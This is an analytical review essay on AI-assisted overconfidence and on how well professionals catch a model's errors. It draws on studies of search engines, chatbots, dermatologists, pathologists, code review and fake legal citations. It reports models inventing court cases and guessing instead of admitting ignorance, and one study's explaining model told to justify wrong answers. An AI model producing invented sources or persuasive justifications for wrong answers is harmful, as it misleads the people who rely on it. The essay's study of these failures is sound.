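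People who couldn't search may have rated themselves lower because they had just found out how little they knew. That would explain the result without anyone confusing the Internet's knowledge with their own. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the finding in four experiments with a better comparison. Participants who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than participants who read the same explanations without searching. Both groups had the information in front of them, so the act of searching itself seems to raise confidence.

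*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who used Google to answer general knowledge questions gave their own thinking and memory higher ratings than those who used only what they knew. They also predicted that they would do better on a second test without the Internet. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, one experiment showed people 50 questions from earlier in the session mixed with 20 new ones, and asked whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the Internet. People who had used Google made more mistakes than people who had used Wikipedia, and more often credited their own memory with something they had found online.

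Ward's explanation for why searching inflates people's confidence is that it is so quick and smooth that they hardly notice they are getting help. Flanagin and Lew (2023), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, tested this by slowing people down. They gave 178 people 15 trivia questions and randomly assigned them to search at once, to think for six seconds before searching, or to write down an answer to every question before searching for any. People who wrote their answers first rated their thinking lower than the other two groups did, and expected to do worse on a future quiz without a search engine. Thinking for six seconds made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that speed causes the illusion. Perhaps writing an answer down works because it leaves people with evidence of what they didn't know. Ratings of memory didn't differ reliably between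 the groups, and all three groups searched, so this experiment can't show how much searching itself inflates confidence.

### Repeating the test with language models

It is less clear that AI has the same effect. In two experiments, *Mind or Machine?* found that using a search engine raised people's opinion of their own minds, but getting online information through a conversational agent didn't. A humanlike agent may even have lowered it. A conversation may make it more obvious to people that the knowledge comes from outside their own minds.

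*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closest to repeating Ward's question about a second test. It asked 704 people, some of whom had practised with an AI assistant, to predict their scores on a final test. Every group slightly underestimated its score, and the groups that had used AI predicted no less accurately than those that hadn't. The paper also cites contrary evidence that the high-school students who did worse in their mathematics exam after practising with a chatbot didn't realise their performance had dropped.

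People overestimate how well they perform with a model's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to work on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that they thought they had solved about 17 but had solved about 13. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises this experiment and another with 452 people, reporting that AI improved scores by about three points and that people overrated themselves by about four. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants had sent the AI a single prompt, so they had seen little that might have made them doubt the answer.

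This differs from the mistake that Fisher and Ward studied. The law-test participants thought the finished work was better than it was, but they didn't necessarily think they had become better at logic. Overrating the work is the more immediate danger for someone deciding whether to check it.

People can also lose track later of what came from the AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants produced ideas and then elaborated on them, with or without AI at each step, and were later asked which parts had come from the AI. They were least accurate when they had used AI for only one of the two steps. Using AI only for the idea cut the odds of correctly remembering who had written the elaboration by 65 percent, which would take someone from being right 90 percent of the time to about 76 percent. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. A pharmacist who edits a model's drafts is similarly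 combining their own work with the AI's, and may remember a dose months later without remembering that it came from the model and that nobody ever looked it up.

People can also underestimate how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use it for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but they used it for 47 percent. On the easier versions, they predicted 20 percent and used it for 38 percent. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, and the paper found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. A pharmacist who believes they ask the model only about unusual drugs may likewise be wrong.

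### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People turn to the handbook because they feel they don't know the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still have this feeling when a model offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and a model that got nearly all of them wrong.

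In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The next experiment also recorded confidence, and half the participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
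|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Offering people money made them ask the AI slightly less often and get more questions right, but hardly any of them went back to saying "I don't know". In another experiment, the researchers repeated the offer before every question, and refusals with AI rose only from 2 to 8 percent. When the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, they declined to answer 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without it.

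Accuracy fell because the study was designed so that the advice was almost always wrong. If the model had usually been right, accepting its answers would have been sensible and scores would have gone up. Participants also couldn't look up the answer and weren't warned that the model was bad at this kind of question. The rise in confidence should worry a pharmacy, because people who would have admitted to having no idea were fairly sure once they had read an answer, although they knew no more about the film than before. In the altered-list experiments, people who learned of the tampering became more careful, but in ordinary use nobody tells people when the model has made a mistake.

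### What readers infer from a model's wording

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and answers with a high probability tend to be right more often. Readers normally see only the model's prose, not these probabilities.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people read its explanations. They recorded the model's probability for its answer, had it write an explanation, and showed the explanation to people, who estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. 301 people judged 40 answers each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

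In a summary by UC Irvine (2025), lead author Mark Steyvers distinguishes two gaps. One, the calibration gap, concerns the level of confidence. Someone is well calibrated if, of the answers they give an 80 percent chance of being right, about 80 percent are right. People were worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models. That was partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right and PaLM 2 only 50 percent. People who expected the models to do better might have been right about an ordinary set of questions.

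The discrimination gap is more serious, because it concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The measure, known as the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the right one got the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so the explanations did little to help them judge which answers to doubt.

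Suppose a pharmacist has 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and has time to look up 200. Checking 200 at random would find about 10 of the errors. If the pharmacist instead checks the 200 that seem most doubtful, and doubts about right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the pharmacist would find about 15 errors with an AUC of 0.6 and about 26 with an AUC of 0.75. A pharmacist who knows the drugs should do better than Steyvers's readers, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects. But someone who has come to depend on the model for those subjects may perform more like those readers.

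Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference small enough to be chance. People did respond to the phrases. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's probability, with "I am not sure" going with a low one, both gaps narrowed.

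But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions. A pharmacist with a handbook mostly needs to know which answers to check. These participants had nothing to look things up in, so doubting the model didn't help them answer correctly.

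These models are old, and later ones may express doubt differently. Steyvers and colleagues point out that a model's stated confidence is less accurate than its internal probabilities. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which four models and a group of people tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and predicting football results.

### How often models guess

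A model can give its user a much clearer signal by declining to answer, and leading models differ widely in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences are not small, though small ones would mean little because the firm didn't run all the models at the same effort setting.

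It is easy to read 59 percent as the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are wrong, which it isn't. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses on a share *h* of the rest, the share of all questions that it gets wrong is:

$$\text{wrong} = h(1 - a)$$

A hypothetical model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other ten, so it gives about 6 wrong answers and declines to answer about 4 times. A second model answers only 30 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the other 70, so it gives about 3 wrong answers and declines about 67 times. About 6 percent of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with nearly 9 percent for the second. A model that guesses far more often can therefore still give more reliable answers, if it gets enough questions right.

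How often a model guesses matters more for what the user can conclude from getting an answer at all. If two models have equal knowledge, the one that seldom guesses declines to answer most of the questions the pharmacist needs to look up in the handbook. An answer from the other is much weaker evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge.

Many products can also search the web, so a model that doesn't know an answer can look it up instead of guessing or admitting ignorance. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested whether five commercial models search when they need to, using questions that any capable model can answer from training and questions about news from two days in November 2025. It concluded that part of what looks like self-knowledge is sensitivity to how the question is worded. The pharmacist therefore can't assume that the model will look up a dose whenever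 its training doesn't cover it.

### Why a directory goes out of date

People usually build a directory by generalising. If a colleague knows the right dose of one kidney drug, she probably knows the dose of another, because she learned them in the same course and uses them on the same ward. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people generalise about models in the same way. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar may assume the friend is also good at constructing sentences. That inference is reasonable for people, but it doesn't reliably hold for models.

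Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash). All three were often right about the other details, but none could correctly name the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. These questions all seem alike to a person, but a model's accuracy depends heavily on whether anyone wrote the answer down in its training text, which the user can't see. So a model may get the adult dose of a drug right and the dose for a small child wrong.

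A single directory entry such as "good at kidney drugs" is therefore too coarse for a model, and finer ones need a lot of evidence. Suppose that a pharmacist checks *n* answers of one kind and finds no mistakes. The highest error rate *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean run follows from:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 60 correct answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 checks without finding an error, and the pharmacist would need another 300 each for children, rare drugs and any other category where the model might behave differently. Most users will never check that many answers. They are also likely to check only what looks odd and count everything else as correct, so their directory will leave out the plausible mistakes.

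Much of this evidence goes out of date when the developer releases a new version. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but its guessing rate was 11 percent, up from Argon's 4 percent. Someone who had learned from Argon that a reply nearly always meant the model knew the answer would trust Carbon's replies too much. A colleague's expertise doesn't normally change overnight, but a chat window can switch to a different model while the name at the top stays the same.

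A directory can also lead someone to trust a model too little. A pharmacist who caught a chatbot inventing references in 2023 may still be checking every reference in 2026. If the current model seldom invents them, the pharmacist's time would be better spent checking doses.

### Confidence and checking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) examined whether such beliefs are related to what people do in their jobs. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks done with these tools. For each task, the workers reported how much critical thinking they had done and how confident they were. People reported less critical thinking if they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more if they were more confident that they could do it themselves.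 People who were confident in their ability to evaluate the output also reported more, according to Akgun and Toker's summary of the survey, whereas general trust in AI made no significant difference. Beliefs about the particular task, which are the kind a directory contains, seem to matter more than general trust.

The survey relies entirely on self-report. Workers recalled their tasks and rated their own thinking and confidence, and nobody checked their work for errors. People who think of themselves as competent may also like to think of themselves as critical. Checking less isn't necessarily a mistake either, because people may have been confident in the AI on just the tasks it does well. Al-Sibai's *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (2025) presents the survey as evidence that skills are fading, but the survey can't establish this because it didn't test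 anyone's skills or follow anyone over time.

The survey is also in tension with the search experiments, because if self-confidence leads people to think harder about a model's output, inflated self-confidence might seem useful. The survey can't distinguish confidence gained by working out hundreds of doses from confidence gained by reading hundreds of fluent answers. A pharmacist who has worked out the doses knows what a wrong one looks like, while a pharmacist whose confidence comes from reading answers may scrutinise the output just as earnestly and still not notice a wrong dose.

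## How well professionals catch a model's errors

Few researchers have counted how many of a model's errors get past the professionals who check its work. The best evidence comes from courts where lawyers have cited cases a model invented, experiments that showed doctors wrong advice, and a software company that opened its code reviews to outsiders.

### Invented cases in court

When a lawyer asks a language model for an earlier decision to cite in support of an argument, the model may invent one, with a plausible name, court and date. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model had invented. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. By 23 November 2026 it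 had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

New cases may be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he mainly credits better models and tools. Some of this fall may disappear as he finds more rulings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 on 17 May and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The quarterly figures account for only about 600 of the 729 added, so he seems to keep adding older cases.

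Most of the people caught in the United States were not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. But entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. The database can't provide a detection rate because it doesn't include fakes that lawyers spot before filing or fakes that nobody notices.

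In one of two English cases that the High Court considered together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a homeless man sued his council for temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI tools for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in web search results without realising what they were. The court didn't establish where the cases came from, but said she could have looked them up on the National Archives website or in a law library. The law centre that had instructed her didn't normally check barristers' citations. The council's solicitor found the problem when he or she looked for the five cases and couldn't find any of them.

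The other case was a claim for £89.4 million. The client had researched the law with public AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor passed the results to the court without checking them. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the real cases didn't support the point they were cited for or contain the words quoted from them.

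The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before relying on them, even when somebody else did the research. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is less specific about how much to check. According to Vaquill, it lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the job, and requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on using generative AI. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whichever tool produced the citations.

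Professionals who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering.

A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a few minutes, using its name or reference number. This requires remembering almost no law, so a lawyer who files an invented case has usually failed to make the effort or find the time. A lawyer who knew the field well might have been suspicious of an unfamiliar case that fitted so neatly, but lawyers have a duty to check every citation, whether or not it seems suspicious.

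Other mistakes in the same papers were harder to catch. The barrister wrote that a housing statute "requires" councils to provide accommodation during a review, when it says that they "may". A reader has to know or check the statute to notice this, just as they have to know or check a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument. Official guidance for English judges, which the High Court quotes, calls AI tools a poor way to find new information that the user can't verify, but says they may serve as a way "to be reminded of material you would recognise as correct". An experienced housing lawyer could use a model this way much more safely than a trainee.

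Experienced professionals don't always check a model's answers, however. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case, apparently from an AI answer in a web search. A few days earlier, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

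Some lawyers have tried to check a model's answer by asking the same model again, which can't work when the model made up the first answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited. According to the High Court, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them instead of trying to find them.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

In experiments, researchers know each doctor's answer before the doctor sees the model's, so they can see whose mind it changed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions each to 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their training. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages it had retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and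 case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own. The assistant's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Readers can also use the paper's counts to separate the decisions by who was right at the start.

| At the start | Decisions | Doctor's final answer was right |
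|---|---|---|
| Doctor and assistant both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Only the assistant right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

Doctors who already had the right answer kept it about 65 percent of the time when the assistant gave a different one. When doctor and assistant were both wrong, the doctor never ended up with the right answer. This is some of the most direct support for the argument's second step, that catching an error takes knowledge of the subject. It isn't conclusive, because the questions both got wrong were probably harder, and some doctors may have seen that the assistant was wrong without being able to find the right answer.

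The doctors corrected 31 of the assistant's 92 wrong answers. They also kept a wrong answer 61 times when the assistant had the right one. The assistant was right on 87.5 percent of the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time.

Doctors caught fewer of the assistant's errors when they thought its citations supported it. When the assistant was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no cited passage supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Looking at a source is normally the check that takes the least knowledge, but here the assistant had chosen the source, and an accurate passage can still fail to settle the question. A genuine dosing table for patients with healthy kidneys could similarly mislead a pharmacist whose patient has kidney disease. The numbers are small,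 and the cases were grouped by the doctors' own judgements, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been the more plausible ones.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials with similar results. Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 didn't reliably improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and had no automatic advantage over the model alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that doctors improved whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but again weren't clearly better than the AI alone. If doctors caught many of a model's errors and seldom rejected its correct answers, the two together should do better than the model alone.

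These trials measured overall performance with whatever mistakes the model happened to make. Jabbour and colleagues instead gave clinicians systematically biased advice. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and showing them a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the harm.

Experience may not help much in catching a model's errors either. Yao cites a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which novice physicians and experienced radiologists both made more wrong diagnoses when given wrong AI advice than when given none. The doctors often went wrong because they monitored their own reasoning or the system poorly.

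The results look better in pathology, where specialists examine tissue samples. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate with AI in 0.6 percent of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations, or 0.2 percent, this was clearly because they had adopted a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so it clearly misled them in one in ten of the cases where it could have. That is still far better than the dermatologists' results. The system classified images instead of writing answers, and the pathologists could look at the tissue themselves.

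In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong one after seeing right advice. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so 7 percent understates how often the experts gave in when it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

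### Cognitive surrender

A doctor who gives up a correct answer may have weighed the evidence and been persuaded, or may have stopped thinking about it. Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's suggestions with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In their preregistered experiments on reasoning, which Yao summarises, people did this and reported higher confidence even after the AI had made mistakes. Yao doesn't describe the participants as professionals, so the experiments are weak evidence of how a pharmacist would act when a patient's safety is at stake.

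For *Cognitive Offloading in Human-GenAI Collaboration*, Xu, Xue and Tarafdar (2026) interviewed 45 professionals at an American public university and concluded that handing more thinking to AI can lead people to accept its output uncritically and do less to make up for its faults. But interviews can't measure how many errors the professionals missed. A person may also accept suggestions uncritically because they have correctly learned that the tool is usually right.

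### Code that nobody comments on

Programmers normally ask a colleague to review a change before adding it to the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to developers' own use of AI and can't say how much of the rest came from it.

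Total volume rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to deal with.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, about nine times as many changes as before received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

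He et al. conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and often they repair it with another change instead. A change therefore counts as a success even if it contains a security hole nobody has found, or if it works today but nobody will be able to modify it in three years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and how easy the code is to maintain. A low share of reversals could mean that the code was good, that the AI reviewers caught the errors, or that people were noticing fewer of them. The number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold at the company's April 2026 level of usage,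 but the number of changes rose more.

The developers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same person in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to approve. The whole team was short of time, regardless of how the code was written.

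Other companies show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no traces of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for the rest. The steep fall in both groups suggests that reviewers were reading less closely, though fewer comments could also mean cleaner code.

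### What would have prevented the failure

These failures can be sorted by what would most likely have led the person to catch the error. In a failure of knowledge, they would have needed to know more, while in a failure of attention, they had the knowledge but didn't apply it. Other failures come from too little time or too little reason to check.

| Failure | What would probably have prevented it | Main cause |
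|---|---|---|
| Lawyers file invented cases | Looking up every case | Time or incentive |
| A lawyer asks ChatGPT to summarise cases it invented | Understanding that it can invent them again | Knowledge of the tool |
| A barrister misstates a statute | Reading it, or knowing housing law | Time or knowledge of the subject |
| Doctors swap a right answer for a wrong one | Testing the advice against their own reasons | Attention |
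| Doctors make the same mistake as the assistant | Knowing more dermatology | Knowledge of the subject |
| Developers approve changes without comment | Having fewer changes to review | Time or incentive |

Lost recall can directly explain only failures caused by not knowing the subject. A lawyer with a perfect memory can still file a brief without opening a law report. In the formula for errors left after checking, lack of time or incentive mostly lowers the share of answers people check, while forgetting lowers the share of errors they catch when they do check.

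Even the dermatologists' shared mistakes support only part of the argument. They show that doctors who don't know an answer struggle to correct the assistant, but Chanda and colleagues didn't test whether using AI had caused the gaps in the doctors' knowledge, and doctors had such gaps long before language models. The barrister was a trainee working beyond her competence, and nobody has shown that AI kept her from learning housing law.

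The dermatologists who gave up a right answer had recorded it just before they saw the assistant's, so they can't have forgotten it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. Attention may have been a problem for the colonoscopy doctors too, if they had stopped searching as hard. Memory could still matter indirectly, because people may give up an answer they half remember more easily than one they are sure of.

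Professionals can miss errors when they are short of time. The law centre in *Ayinde* was a charity with few staff and many cases. The barrister said she had been extremely busy and that nobody had checked her written work, though her chambers disputed her account of the supervision. Professionals can have even less time if they no longer remember what they need to know. A pharmacist who remembers which drugs the kidneys clear has to look up less and can check more patients in an hour.

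Incentives may explain why the council's solicitor, rather than the law centre, found the five fake cases. He stood to gain from finding errors in his opponent's work, while the law centre trusted the barrister it had hired. The software company's target counted finished changes, so careful reviews did not help meet it. Penalties give lawyers some reason to check, but Vaquill puts the median penalty at $3,000 for American entries that involve a lawyer and a sum of money. People who trust the tool may see even less reason to check. In Lee and colleagues' survey of knowledge workers, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

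These records probably understate how often missing knowledge is to blame. Anyone can prove that a case doesn't exist, so invented cases get recorded in judgments and databases. But if the model leaves out a line of cases that would have helped the client, and the lawyer no longer remembers it, the brief still looks sound. The opponent has no reason to mention the omission, and the judge may never hear of it.

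## Ways to keep the checker competent

The third step of the argument against delegated recall is that nothing replaces the knowledge people lose. The handbook replaces that knowledge when the pharmacist decides to look up a dose, but not when a wrong dose looks normal or a drug is missing from the model's list. Researchers have proposed many remedies for such cases but tested few of them on professionals.

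### Sources and quoted passages

Many chatbots attach references to their answers, so users can check a claim without remembering anything about it. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier experiments found that people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still relied on it too much. But the presence of sources also made people more confident, and many never opened the links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time with every chatbot, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

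Quoting the relevant passage beside the answer lets readers check it without opening the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the American public to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and another saw a second model's explanation of the answer.

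| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is an estimate from the two before it. Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups, but people who read the explanations accepted nearly everything, including most of the wrong answers. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss this. The explaining model was instructed to justify each answer, right or wrong, which is close to the worst case. Explanations that give the case for and against an answer might do less harm.

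Showing the checker relevant source passages is an easy way to save time, and it can help them catch a false statement without having to remember the details. Passages help little with omissions. If software picks passages to match the four drugs the model named, they may not mention the fifth, which the model left out. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who worked from excerpts were quicker but missed more of the key information.

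### Judging before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users record their own view before they see the model's, so that the model's answer can't shape it. The record also lets an auditor see who changed their mind. Experiments only partly support this recommendation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites research, including work by Buçinca and colleagues from 2021, in which measures that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI but didn't make people better at relying on it only when it was right.

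Recording a judgement first evidently doesn't give people the confidence to defend it. The dermatologists in Chanda's trial and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* all did this, and some still gave up a correct judgement.

Working out the doses before consulting the model may still be worthwhile for other reasons. It gives the pharmacist practice and a set of answers to compare with the model's list, but it means doing the whole job before the model helps. A quicker version would be to tick which of the twelve drugs the kidneys clear, then ask the model for doses. That would expose the missing fifth drug, provided the pharmacist still remembers which drugs to tick. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance, so employers might have to insist on it.

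### Feedback on how much people delegate

People are poor judges of how much they hand over to AI, so showing them how much they do might help. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Everyone did ten practice problems in fraction arithmetic and then six test problems without AI. During practice, four of the five groups could use an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers only on request.

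After each practice problem, people in the feedback groups got a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time. The message didn't tell them to ask for less help. People in the reward groups got 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points weren't worth any money.

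| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half (1.51). The researchers had predicted both directions in advance and used one-tailed tests. Both effects would have narrowly missed significance in two-tailed tests. The reward had no reliable effect on either outcome. It did lead people to use the assistant on fewer problems overall, and those people reported more mental effort than people who got feedback.

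Feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for one full answer after another. People who had just asked for a full answer asked for the next one too 70 percent of the time without feedback and 56 percent with it. But the people who got feedback scored about the same as those who had no AI, and the AI-only group did not score reliably worse than either. The feedback therefore had little harm to prevent, perhaps because fewer than 40 percent of the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer.

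A pharmacy could send its staff a similar note, such as "you asked for the finished dose for 34 of your last 40 patients". This takes little effort, though somebody has to log what staff ask, and staff may fear that a manager will use the log against them. The evidence comes from a single session of school arithmetic with an assistant whose answers were reliable. It suggests that feedback can reduce how much practice people lose, but it doesn't show that anyone became better at catching a model's errors.

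### Regular work without the model

Airline pilots faced this problem long before language models. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the flying the automation did. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

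According to a set of NASA slides, hand-eye skills last without regular practice once learned well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice. Working out a dose is clearly the second kind of skill. The study was small, though, and can't show how quickly such skills fade. Casner and colleagues also concluded that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation, so a pharmacist who thinks hard about each of the model's answers might lose less skill than one who glances at them.

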